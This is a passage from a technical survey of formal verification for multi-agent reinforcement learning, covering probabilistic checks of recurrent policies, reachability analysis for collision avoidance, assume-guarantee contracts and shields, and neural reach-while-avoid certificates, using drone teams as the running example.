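Because the joint state space is so large, some researchers still check agents separately. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) does this for policies with memory. Its method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how often a policy would choose a forbidden action, rather than proving that it never will.

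The main difficulty is finding out which hidden states are feasible. During training, the researchers record each hidden state and the environment state in which it arose. They then train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state could occur in a given situation. To check a situation, RNN-ProVe draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and feeds the rest to the policy with the current observation. It then calculates the share that lead to a forbidden action.

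The classifier makes the estimates much more accurate. In the smallest test, a single agent had to avoid obstacles on a 4 × 4 grid. A much slower exact calculation found violations in 1.44 per cent of feasible hidden states, and RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42 per cent. Random sampling without the classifier gave 23.87 per cent, because most of the sampled hidden states could never arise in practice.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, determines how many samples the method needs. To estimate a rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the estimate is further off, it is enough to take

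N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, that is about 10,400. The classifier needs a similar test on examples that it did not train on. The total error bound adds the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error. In the paper's example these are 1, 2 and 2 percentage points, for a total of 5 points at 99.9 per cent confidence. Halving an error allowance requires four times as many samples, so the method is poorly suited to very rare failures.

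The team experiments used a task in which two agents must push a box that neither can move alone. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The property to verify was that both agents choose "push" when they are in position at the box. The table shows results averaged over ten trained policies, with a million candidate hidden states and 99 per cent confidence.

| Task | Grid | Memory units | Estimated violations | Error bound |
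|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one agent | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 points |
| Navigation, one agent | 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
| Navigation, one agent | 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 points |
| Box pushing, two agents | 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| Box pushing, two agents | 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

In both box-pushing tests, the error bound is larger than the estimate. Taken at face value, the bound on the smaller grid allows a true rate anywhere from zero to 2.94 per cent. However, once trained, the classifier and policy needed less than 0.05 seconds per test, while the exact method did not finish the largest navigation task within 45 minutes.

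The guarantee is weaker than it looks because Marzari and Marchesini's theorem bounds the error in the violating share of all hidden states, but they report the violating share of feasible ones. In the smallest navigation task, the classifier accepted about 13 per cent of the candidates, so the reported share is about eight times as large as the share of all hidden states. A small error in the latter could therefore become a much larger error in the reported share.

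The method counts a rare hidden state as heavily as a common one, so the percentages are not failure rates in operation either. During training, each agent had particular partners, and the classifier learned from that training which hidden states are feasible. A new partner could change what an agent observes and lead it into hidden states that the classifier would wrongly reject. A separate check of one agent can therefore depend on its partner even if the check does not include the partner's network.

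### Which team properties the definition covers

Marzari and Marchesini define a team violation as a violation by at least one agent. In symbols, the team violates its property if

there is an agent i and a feasible hidden state hᵢ such that fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) ≤ 0,

where fᵢ is agent i's policy with an added output that is positive only if its action is acceptable, and oᵢ is its current observation. The team's numerical score is the violation rate of its worst agent.

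There is a good case for this definition because, under decentralized execution, an agent's action depends only on its own observation and memory. The verifier can therefore check each agent separately and run the checks in parallel. Six agents need six checks instead of one check over all their combined memories. Splitting up the team requirement loses nothing if it consists of one requirement per agent.

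Many useful requirements have this form. For example, no drone may enter a prohibited zone, every drone must turn back when its battery is low, and no drone may fire without authorisation. Although the box-pushing property sounds like a property of teamwork, it fits too, because "both agents push" means only that agent 1 pushes and agent 2 pushes. It does not cover whether the agents reach the box at the same time.

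The definition does not cover the head-on collision. If the individual requirement is "step aside for an oncoming drone", a drone that steps right and one that steps left both satisfy it, so there is no violation under the definition even though they collide. The engineer could forbid stepping left, which would rule out this mixed pair but also reject a safe team in which both drones step left.

Altmann and colleagues' formula for emergence compares the verdict on the team with the combined result of separate checks. If a verifier defines the team verdict as that combined result, the two can never differ, so the verifier cannot detect the failures that Altmann and colleagues built their bottleneck example to show.

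Even when a requirement can be split into one requirement per agent, the worst agent's score can understate the team's risk. If six agents each violate their requirement in 2 per cent of cases, independently of one another, at least one does so in about 11 per cent of cases, but the worst agent's score is still 2 per cent. That score would be accurate for the team if all six always failed together, as copies of one network might when they receive the same observations.

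The survey by Marzari and colleagues appeared in July 2026, two months after the RNN-ProVe paper, and two of its three authors also wrote that paper. It repeats the definition and lists the definition's main weakness as an open problem. Marzari and colleagues ask when verifying agents separately is enough to guarantee the safety of the team, and how a verifier should handle coordination that exists only in the agents' hidden states, such as a drone's memory that its partner tends to step right.

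### When separate proofs are enough

Separate proofs are enough when the team requirement is a list of individual requirements and each proof holds whatever the other agents do. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, a proof that a drone stays out of a prohibited zone must account for the air that a passing drone's rotors push against it, and for every observation and message its partners could cause it to receive.

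Separate proofs can also establish a relation between agents if the individual requirements imply it. Suppose three drones work in separate sectors with gaps of at least one metre between them. If an engineer proves that each drone stays in its own sector whatever the others do, no two drones can come closer than one metre. The engineer does not need to predict the other drones' routes or conventions for any of these proofs. Separate altitude bands would work the same way.

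Adalat and colleagues use a concept that makes this precise for single decisions. A *local action rectangle* gives each agent i a set of permitted actions Rᵢ and consists of every combination the agents could choose from those sets. If Safe is the set of safe joint actions, separate permissions are enough whenever

R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N ⊆ Safe.

In the head-on example, the first rectangle permits A to step right and B to either step right or hold its course, because both combinations are safe. Replacing "right" with "left" gives a second safe rectangle. But both drones' permissions must come from the same rectangle. If an engineer takes A's from the first and B's from the second, A steps right, B may step left, and they can collide.

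Finding suitable sets is harder when agents have limited views, because an agent must use the same set in all situations it cannot tell apart. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a method that turns this search into a logic problem, so a solver can determine whether suitable sets exist.

Even when suitable sets exist, they may rule out useful teamwork. Drones that must stay in their own sectors cannot collide, but they also cannot take over a lost partner's work.

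## Reachability analysis for several neural controllers

If drones share airspace, a proof that they won't collide has to cover their networks together. Reachability analysis can do this by treating the vehicles and their controllers as a single neural feedback loop. The verifier can work forward from the starting states or backward from a collision, and for agents that dodge each other, the proof may succeed in only one direction.

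### Stacking the controllers, and splitting them again

The direct approach is to combine the drones' neural networks and equations of motion into one large system, then compute its reachable sets as for a single vehicle. If each drone's state consists of two position values and two velocity values, three drones have a joint state of 12 values.

Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used stacking as a baseline and developed a faster method for agents that respond to only a few neighbours. They describe agent i's motion as

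xᵢ(k + 1) = Aᵢᵢ xᵢ(k) + Σ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + Bᵢ uᵢ(k) + wᵢ(k), summed over agent i's neighbours j.

Here xᵢ(k) is the agent's state at step k, and uᵢ is the command from its network, which receives the states of the agent and its neighbours. The A matrices describe how those states affect the agent's next state, Bᵢ describes the effect of the command, and wᵢ is a known outside influence.

Agent i's next state depends only on agent i and its neighbours, so the verifier can process the agents one at a time. It starts with a box for each agent, which gives the lowest and highest possible value of every state variable. From agent i's box and its neighbours' boxes, it computes a new box that must contain agent i's next state. It finds each side of the new box by solving a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem in which quadratic inequalities enclose the ReLU units, much as straight lines do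 in a linear relaxation. Once every agent has a new box, the verifier moves on to the next step.

The main test was a line of vehicles, each controlled to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead. The neural controllers had two hidden layers of 15 ReLU units and imitated model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans several steps ahead. The table gives the computing time in seconds.

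| Vehicles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle by vehicle | 3.9 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| All vehicles stacked | 4.0 | 75.4 | 562.9 | 3,636.6 | 41,025.1 |

With five vehicles, the stacked calculation took more than 11 hours and the split one took 21 seconds. Gates and colleagues report that both gave the same bounds. This is probably because both store their results as boxes, which discard any relationship between the vehicles' states.

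That loss can stop a verifier from proving that a safe system is safe. Suppose wind carries two drones along a line, always two metres apart. If the first could be anywhere between 0 and 3 metres along the line, the second could be anywhere between 2 and 5. The boxes overlap, so a verifier that has only the boxes cannot rule out a collision. The vehicle test avoids this problem because each vehicle's state includes the error in its distance to the one ahead, so its own box limits how close the two can get.

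The largest test covered nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds each. The vehicles started with distance errors of at most 0.1 and speeds between 19.95 and 20.05, presumably in metres and metres per second. In another version, the vehicles' dynamics could differ from the model by 1 per cent, which made the reachable sets larger. A second example, a power network with four areas, covered three one-second steps. All these tests used short horizons and narrow starting sets. Each vehicle also had only one neighbour. The reduction in computation would be smaller for a drone that responds to all its teammates, because each calculation would then include the whole team's state.

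### Why convex forward sets fail for agents that dodge

Vehicles in a line can only speed up or slow down, but drones can pass each other on either side. Suppose a drone passes 1.5 metres to the left of a mast from some starting positions and 1.5 metres to the right from others, so its sideways position relative to the mast is −1.5 or 1.5. A box is *convex*, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Even the smallest convex set that contains −1.5 and 1.5 also contains 0, where the mast stands, so tighter bounds do not help.

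Splitting the starting positions into smaller regions helps where every drone in a region turns the same way. But regions that straddle the boundary between turning left and turning right may have to be very small before their reachable sets stop covering the mast.

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, using one agent that steers around a stationary one. They merged both controllers into one system and computed convex forward reachable sets. The sets covered the stationary agent, although no simulated path touched it. This false alarm arises because the moving agent can pass safely on either side, so training it to avoid obstacles more reliably would not fix the problem.

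### Working backward from a collision

ReBAR, short for relative backward reachability, is Dong and colleagues' alternative. It starts from a collision and asks where the two agents could have been one step earlier. On an ordinary map, this question is nearly useless, because two moving agents could collide almost anywhere. ReBAR therefore uses only agent j's position relative to agent i:

p = (xⱼ − xᵢ, yⱼ − yᵢ).

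The *collision set* C contains the relative positions that are too close. For agents with a radius of 0.5, Dong and colleagues use the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1. The *backprojection set* P contains every relative position from which the two trained policies could cause a collision at the next step:

P = {p(t) : p(t + 1) is in C when both agents follow their policies}.

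A one-dimensional example shows how to use these sets. Two drones on a line collide if the gap between them is at most 1 metre. If each drone moves away from the other by a quarter of the gap, a gap of p becomes 1.5p. A collision at the next step then requires a current gap of at most 0.67 metres, so the drones must already be colliding. If each drone moves towards the other by a tenth of the gap, p becomes 0.8p. P then includes gaps of up to 1.25 metres, so drones that are 1.2 metres apart and not yet colliding will collide one step later.

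In two dimensions, P can have an irregular shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon P̄. For each side, or *facet*, of the polygon, the engineer picks a direction a. The solver then finds

the smallest value of a · p(t),

subject to three conditions: the joint state lies in a stated domain, both agents follow their policies for one step, and p(t + 1) is in C. If the smallest value is b, every point in P satisfies a · p ≥ b, which gives one side of the polygon.

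Each of these problems is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit with input z and output y fits this form if the solver adds a switch δ that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ,

where M is larger than z can ever be in size. Setting δ = 1 forces y to equal z, and setting δ = 0 forces y to equal 0. The solver needs one switch for every unit whose setting it cannot work out in advance, and the switches account for most of the difficulty.

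The pair is *verified safe* if P̄ lies entirely inside C. The proof is by induction. If the agents are not colliding now, their relative position is outside C and therefore outside P̄, so they cannot collide at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so a one-step calculation covers a flight of any length.

P̄ is convex too, but filling in gaps does less harm here. If P lies inside the square, so does every straight line between two points of P. A polygon whose sides run in the same four directions as the square's then also stays inside it.

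The induction assumes that the agents stay inside the domain, which an engineer has to establish separately. It also checks only the end of each step, so it can miss a collision during the step. In the tests below, an agent could move up to one unit per step in each direction, so the relative position could jump from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1). Both points are outside the square, but halfway between them the agents' centres are only 0.78 apart and the agents overlap.

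### Two agents that imitate an avoidance rule

Dong and colleagues tested ReBAR on two networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision-avoidance rule. The networks learned from a million examples in a 10 × 10 area, with one agent heading for (9, 5) and the other for (5, 9). Their average squared error fell to 0.001, but ReBAR did not verify the pair as safe everywhere. The polygon extended beyond the collision set, especially where agent 2 was below and to the right of agent 1. From there, agent 2 must cross agent 1's path to reach its goal.

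The low training error was an average over random positions, but one bad position can cause a collision. The analysis also allowed each measured coordinate to be wrong by up to 0.5, as much as an agent's radius. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the danger came from imperfect imitation and how much from sensor error.

Dong and colleagues write that the polygon captured unsafe cases that two million simulations missed. The method can support this claim for points on the polygon's edges, because for each side the solver finds a specific joint state that leads to a collision. But the polygon also fills in gaps, so some positions inside it may be safe.

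The polygon, which took 11 seconds to compute, is still useful when the offline proof fails. During operation, the agents have uncertain estimates of their positions. A small *linear program*, with no switches or neural networks, checks whether any relative position consistent with those estimates lies in P̄. If none does, the agents cannot collide at the next step. This check took 1.4 milliseconds on average.

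The check raised an alarm in one example, where agent 2 was to the right of agent 1 and slightly below it, but not in another, where agent 2 was to the left and slightly above. The minimum distance allowed by the estimates was the same in both examples, 1.5 horizontally and 0 vertically. A simple distance limit would therefore have given the same result for both, even though the agents in the first were heading towards each other's paths. To check more steps ahead, ReBAR can use P̄ as the new collision set and repeat the calculation, which Dong and colleagues did for up to five steps.

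### The time needed to share positions

The 1.4 milliseconds do not include the time to collect all the agents' positions, which can take much longer over radio. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight drones outdoors. To check for collisions, each drone broadcast a forward reachable box containing its possible positions over the next four seconds, and took avoiding action if it received a box that overlapped its own. A full check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, of which broadcasting took roughly 300 to 500. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about five metres during a full check.

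The boxes start from the drone's estimated position and velocity, with an allowance for GPS error. The drone first computes a box using large time steps, then keeps halving the steps until time runs out, because smaller steps give tighter boxes. In one example, a computation limit of one millisecond produced overlapping boxes and a false alarm, while 50 milliseconds was enough to produce boxes that did not overlap.

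This calculation uses no neural policy, so a drone doesn't need to know its partners' networks. But the boxes come from a simple model that extends each drone's current motion. If a learned policy made a drone swerve sharply just after a broadcast, the drone could leave its box before the next broadcast. ReBAR's polygon accounts for the policies' reactions, but only for the particular networks it analysed.

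### Larger teams, checked in pairs

For more than two agents, Dong and colleagues run ReBAR on every pair and call the method ReBAR-MA. If no agents are colliding at the start and every pair passes, no two agents can collide. They tested it on teams of two to ten agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units. The time per pair ranged from about 200 to 320 seconds and rose only moderately with team size.

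Ten agents form 45 pairs. At 320 seconds each, checking them one after another takes about four hours, though separate computers could check pairs in parallel. Replacing one agent would require rechecking nine pairs, which would take about 48 minutes one after another.

A pairwise proof in ReBAR-MA can account for the other agents' influence, because each policy receives the joint state of the whole team. Suppose drones A and B pass each other safely when alone, but A swerves into B when drone C appears. ReBAR-MA can catch this. Dong and colleagues' program for A and B treats C's position as a free variable that can take any value in the domain. The program contains A's and B's networks but not C's, so a successful proof holds wherever C is and whatever policy it follows, as long as C stays in the domain.

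This generality also makes the proof harder to obtain. If C could cause a collision between A and B from even one position, the proof fails for that pair, even if C's own policy would never take it there. A team that relies on its members keeping to certain routes could therefore fail verification even though it is safe in practice.

The ten-agent test measures how long the calculation takes. It does not show that ten agents can pass each other safely, because Dong and colleagues did not train these agents to avoid each other and the analysis found unsafe positions. The paper reports a complete proof of safety only for the pair in which one agent stays still.

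The method also assumes linear dynamics and feedforward ReLU networks without memory. It handled agents controlled by acceleration as well as by velocity, but real quadrotors have nonlinear dynamics. All the networks learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Every agent received the joint state, which most drones under decentralized execution do not have. Dong and colleagues list policies with limited observations as future work.

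### Exact forward analysis of agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, avoid the problem with convex sets in a different way. Their method treats the whole team, including each agent's hidden state, as one system and describes exactly which joint states it can reach. The positions to the left and right of a mast stay separate, so the verifier does not have to include the mast between them. The method also tracks each agent's memory forward from known starting values, so it includes only hidden states that can occur.

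The method first tries bound propagation, which is fast but approximate. If that is inconclusive, it encodes the team's behaviour as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with a new set of variables for every time step. The bounds from the first stage often show that a ReLU unit is always on or always off, so the MILP doesn't need a binary variable for it. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of on/off combinations grows exponentially. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) gives this amount of computation as the reason many verifiers use approximations.

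Hosseini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train teams of two and four agents to reach landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents could start anywhere in a square two units wide, a much larger share of their working area than the narrow starting sets in the vehicle test. With four agents and nine steps, the recurrent layers alone amount to 4 × 16 × 9 = 576 units, compared with 80 units for a pair of agents in ReBAR-MA. Hosseini and colleagues found that computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

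The team experiments checked two properties of the first agent, both with time limits of up to nine steps. One required the agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other required it to keep returning to a landmark within the time limit. Neither property concerned collisions, but the verifier still had to model the whole team because each agent observes all the others' positions.

At least one of the results reported by Hosseini and colleagues seems to be mislabeled. They write that the team satisfied the first property and failed the second, but under their definitions, an agent that stays at a landmark for the required time also satisfies the second property.

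The table compares the largest team tested with each method.

| | Team | Each agent's network | What the calculation covers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues | 9 vehicles in a line | two layers of 15 units | 5 steps | imitation |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 agents, in pairs | two layers of 20 units | 1 step, or any number if every pair passes | imitation |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 4 agents | two recurrent layers of 8 units | time limits of up to 9 steps | reinforcement learning |

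### Networks that perceive and programs that decide

In some systems, a neural network only interprets the surroundings, and a conventional program or a person chooses the action. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues developed a method for verifying such *neural-symbolic* agents in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020). They tested it on aircraft with a neural collision-avoidance system. In their two-aircraft example, the system gives each pilot an instruction every second, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with it.

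They state properties in a limited form of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). For example,

⟪own⟫ Xᵏ safe

means that the pilot of the first aircraft has a strategy that guarantees the two aircraft are safe after k steps, whatever the other pilot does. Without a limit on k, the verification problem is undecidable. With a limit, the method can translate the property into MILPs, and this translation gives a correct answer in every case. The problem is still at least as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

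A positive answer means a safe response exists, but does not show that the pilot will choose it. Akintunde and colleagues also define a stronger kind of property that requires safety no matter what a chosen group of agents does. If that group includes both pilots, the property would cover every response the instructions permit.

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) adds probabilities. Two agents use neural networks to classify what they perceive, then choose actions at the same time, and their combined actions determine the probability of each next state. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines these games for any number of agents, but its collision-avoidance example also has two aircraft. *Finite-horizon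 Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) is about finding equilibria over a limited number of steps.

This work on games computes good strategies instead of checking learned policies, so it could help an engineer whose trained team has failed a check. However, Yan and colleagues note that no general algorithm computes strategies for games in which the agents observe only part of the state.

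## Assume-guarantee contracts between learned agents

Reachability analysis of a team must model several networks together, and engineers have to repeat much of it whenever they replace a drone. An *assume-guarantee contract* lets them check each agent separately. The contract is a guarantee about one agent's behaviour that holds if its surroundings meet a stated assumption. A new partner can run any network whose behaviour satisfies that assumption.

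### The proof rules

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "assuming A, component C guarantees G". For two components, the basic rule is

if ⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨φ⟩, then ⟨true⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ⟨φ⟩.

Here "true" means no assumption, and C₁ ∥ C₂ means both components run together. The first component guarantees G₁ whatever the second does. The second ensures the team property φ as long as G₁ holds, so together they ensure φ. The rule extends to longer chains in which each agent relies only on earlier agents.

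Drones that share airspace usually depend on each other, which suggests a circular rule:

if ⟨G₂⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, then ⟨true⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩.

This rule is not valid in general. Suppose each drone promises to take off eventually if the other does. Both can stay on the ground forever without breaking their promises, because neither assumption comes true.

For safety properties, the circular rule is sound if each drone's promise relies only on what happened at earlier steps. The engineer proves that both promises hold at the first step, and that each drone keeps its promise at step t + 1 if both promises held at every step up to t. If a drone ever broke its promise, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both promises would have held at every earlier step, so the drone must have kept its promise at this step too, which is a contradiction. The argument also rules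 out both drones failing at the same step, since neither relies on what the other does during that step. The argument doesn't work for the promise to take off eventually, because there is no first step at which a drone breaks that promise.

### Two drones on a line

Two drones approach each other on a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Under their contract, each drone advances at most 1 metre per step and does not advance if the gap is under 3 metres. A gap of 3 metres or more therefore shrinks by at most 2 metres in a step, which leaves at least 1 metre, and a smaller gap does not shrink. If the gap starts at 1 metre or more, it never falls below 1 metre.

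So far neither promise depends on the other. But suppose the engineer has verified each network only for gaps of at least 1 metre. Whether a drone stays within that range depends partly on its partner, so the reasoning becomes circular. The timing argument still works, because if both drones have kept their promises up to now, the gap is at least 1 metre. Both networks are therefore within their verified range, and the drones will keep their promises for the next step too.

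Now replace one drone with a partner that advances 2.5 metres per step. From a gap of 3 metres, the two together advance 3.5 metres and collide, although the original drone moved only 1 metre, as promised. Its own proof is still correct, but the team proof relied on an assumption that is now false. To admit the faster partner, the engineer has to change both contracts. If the drones can advance v₁ and v₂ metres per step, each must stop when the gap is less than

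1 + v₁ + v₂ metres,

which is 4.5 metres for this pair. The original drone would need a new check, and perhaps retraining, even though nobody has changed its network. Sensor errors have a similar effect. If a reading of the gap can be wrong by 0.2 metres, two of the original drones must stop at a reading of 3.2 metres instead of 3.

A monitor should check the assumption as well as the promise, because one that checked only the original drone's promise would have found nothing wrong before the crash. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring for agents built on language models. In one example, an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorisation.

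### Enforcing contracts with a filter

A *shield* is a filter that removes any action that could lead to a violation, and the policy chooses among the actions that remain. Engineers do not have to verify the neural network, because the shield would block a bad choice, but they must compute the shield from a model of the system.

Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for a simulated line of cars. Once a second, each car brakes, accelerates or holds its speed, and the distance to the car ahead must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because a crash from behind would stop it and leave it unable to control that distance. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the one behind will not hit it. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the guarantees can be established from the rear forward without circular reasoning.

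The computation of a joint shield for three cars was stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When the maximum distance was reduced from 200 metres to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds and was reused throughout a line of ten cars.

The shielded cars had a total cost of 26,435, the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds. The best policy trained without a shield scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. These totals correspond to average gaps of about 29 and 19 metres. The shield probably accounts for only part of the difference, since the two policies also came from different learning methods. In a second task, a simulated chemical plant, the shielded agents had the lower cost, 172 compared with 291. Removing unsafe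 actions can make learning easier by leaving agents fewer options to explore.

Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises. In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal, so it could never safely enter a doorway if the holders could leave at any moment. The contract therefore requires each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal.

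To certify a set of promises, their program first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. It then takes all the states in which no promise is broken and removes any state where the agents cannot be given separate permissions that would keep the team within the remaining states. Each removal can cause other states to fail this test, so the program repeats it until no more states are removed. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its own list of permitted actions.

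Suppose each drone on the line can advance 0 or 1 metre and the gap is a whole number of metres. At a gap of 3, the program can let both drones advance, and at a gap of 1, it can let neither advance. At a gap of 2, it can let one advance if the other must stop. This is less restrictive than the handwritten contract, which stops both, but the drones have to agree beforehand on which one may move.

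In the largest tasks, the program considered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. A second algorithm then tried the certified contracts during training and favoured those that earned more reward. In three of the six tasks, no ordinary separate shields existed for the chosen safety requirements. Where they did exist, teams with contract shields earned more reward than teams with ordinary ones, and their reward approached that of a centrally controlled team.

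The guarantee depends on a finite model that includes every relevant transition, so a gust missing from the model could invalidate the guarantee. Each agent must also be able to work out its current permissions from its own observations and the contract in force, so a drone must be able to measure the gap to apply a rule about it.

### Training agents to satisfy contracts

Contracts can also determine what each agent learns. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide a team task into events such as pressing a plate or reaching a goal. An *automaton*, a diagram of states connected by events, describes the orders in which these events may occur. Their main example is a maze in which a chess king, knight and rook press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The team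 must press the yellow plate twice, and each press counts as a separate event because each may suit a different piece.

A contract is a tuple

C = (X, 𝒜, t, p, μ).

X is the set of events the contract covers, and 𝒜 is an automaton that tracks progress. For each event, t is the time limit, p is the required probability of success, and μ gives the probability of each possible next event. An agent satisfies the contract if it follows μ and, from every situation in which an event might have to begin, completes that event within t with probability at least p. The agent may assume that the team has reached the right stage of the task and that agents with no part in the current event stay idle.

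Klukas and Neary prove that they can split the team's automaton into one small automaton per event. Each has three states, which mark whether the team may need the event later, can carry it out now, or no longer needs it. The small automata run together reproduce the original task exactly, provided it has a single end state that the team can reach from every other state. They also show that if one component satisfies C₁ and another satisfies C₂, the two together satisfy the combined contract, as long as the contracts cover different events and the assignments are compatible (the knight, for example, cannot hold down two plates at once).

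The IHA-MARL algorithm alternates between assigning events to agents and training the agents' policies. An optimiser chooses an agent and a required success probability for each event, so that the team reaches its target with as little further improvement as possible. The algorithm then trains up to ten of the policies that fall furthest short of their required probabilities, tests each in 128 episodes, and runs the optimiser again.

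In the maze, after about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts at its yellow plate and 55 per cent of attempts at the throne. The optimiser then switched to another route and reassigned several plates. By 2.75 million steps, the six events on the new route had estimated success rates of 98 to 100 per cent. If these rates were guaranteed minimums, the team would finish at least 96 per cent of the time. The paper reports one recorded run, in which the team completed the maze.

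Klukas and Neary also tested two button-pressing tasks and a kitchen task, with five training runs of each. Their teams succeeded in every final test, but because they carried out only one event at a time, some took slightly longer than the comparison teams. In short timing tests, the comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train as IHA-MARL. In the kitchen task, they took 1,369 to 1,447 seconds, compared with 132 for IHA-MARL. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that these timings don't isolate the effect of their approach, because their agents learned tables of action values while the comparison methods trained neural networks.

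The experiments do not prove that the agents satisfied their contracts, because a contract covers the worst starting situation and the tests measured average success over sampled ones. If an agent always fails from one starting position in a hundred and always succeeds from the rest, its average is 99 per cent and its worst case is zero. Klukas and Neary point out that their estimates are not certified. The assumption that idle agents do not interfere is also unsuitable for drones, because a hovering drone is an obstacle, whereas pieces in the maze can share a square.

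Klukas and Neary write that *Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning* (Kazemi et al., 2024) had already brought assumptions and guarantees into reinforcement learning, but that, to their knowledge, earlier work of this kind did not keep the full set of rules for combining contracts.

### Certificates that include the neighbours

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) use a verifier on neural controllers in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. Each agent's condition relies on its neighbours much as a contract would, though they don't call these conditions contracts. Neural networks compute each agent's Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which is zero at the agent's target, and its barrier function hᵢ, which is negative when the agent is unsafe.

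To show that the agents reach their targets, the verifier checks a limit on how fast each Vᵢ can change. For two drones, the limits might be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Each drone corrects its own error but may be pushed off course by the other's. Adding the two lines gives

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(V₁ + V₂),

so the total error shrinks towards zero. If each drone's error affected the other three times as strongly, the total could grow.

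The safety condition sets a minimum for the rate of change of hᵢ:

dhᵢ/dt ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ + Σ μᵢⱼhⱼ, summed over agent i's neighbours j,

where every μᵢⱼ for a neighbour is zero or positive. When agent i reaches the edge of its safe region, hᵢ is zero. If its neighbours are safe, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. This is a continuous-time version of the circular argument.

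Training alternates with verification. When the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the algorithm adds that state and 20 slightly altered copies to the training data, then trains again. The conditions include a margin for errors in the learned model of the physics. However, Zhou and colleagues measure the largest model error on a grid of states, so the error between grid points could be larger than the proof allows.

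Training and verification took about 2,200 seconds for three vehicles and 7,200 for six, and did not finish for 30 or 300. Zhou and colleagues therefore reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for the larger groups without further training or verification. But their theorem on reuse, as stated, matches every vehicle in the new group to a different vehicle in the original one, so it cannot cover a move from three vehicles to 300.

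The convergence condition can fail as a group grows. Suppose robots stand in a row, each correcting its own error at a rate of 2, while each adjacent robot's error pushes it off course at a rate of 1.2. For n robots, the slowest-shrinking combination of errors changes at a rate of

−2 + 2.4 cos(π/(n + 1)).

The rate is −0.30 for three robots, so the errors die out. For five robots it is +0.08, and the same individual conditions no longer prove convergence. The safety condition does not have this problem. An engineer could recalculate the rate for a larger group without verifying the networks again.

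In simulation, the certified vehicles had an average time to collision of 27.9 seconds, compared with 27.4 for vehicles using the original controller and 24.0 for those whose certificates ignored their neighbours. The certified vehicles' speed-tracking error was 12 per cent higher than the original controller's, which is a fairly small drawback if the proof holds.

### Finding contracts for trained policies

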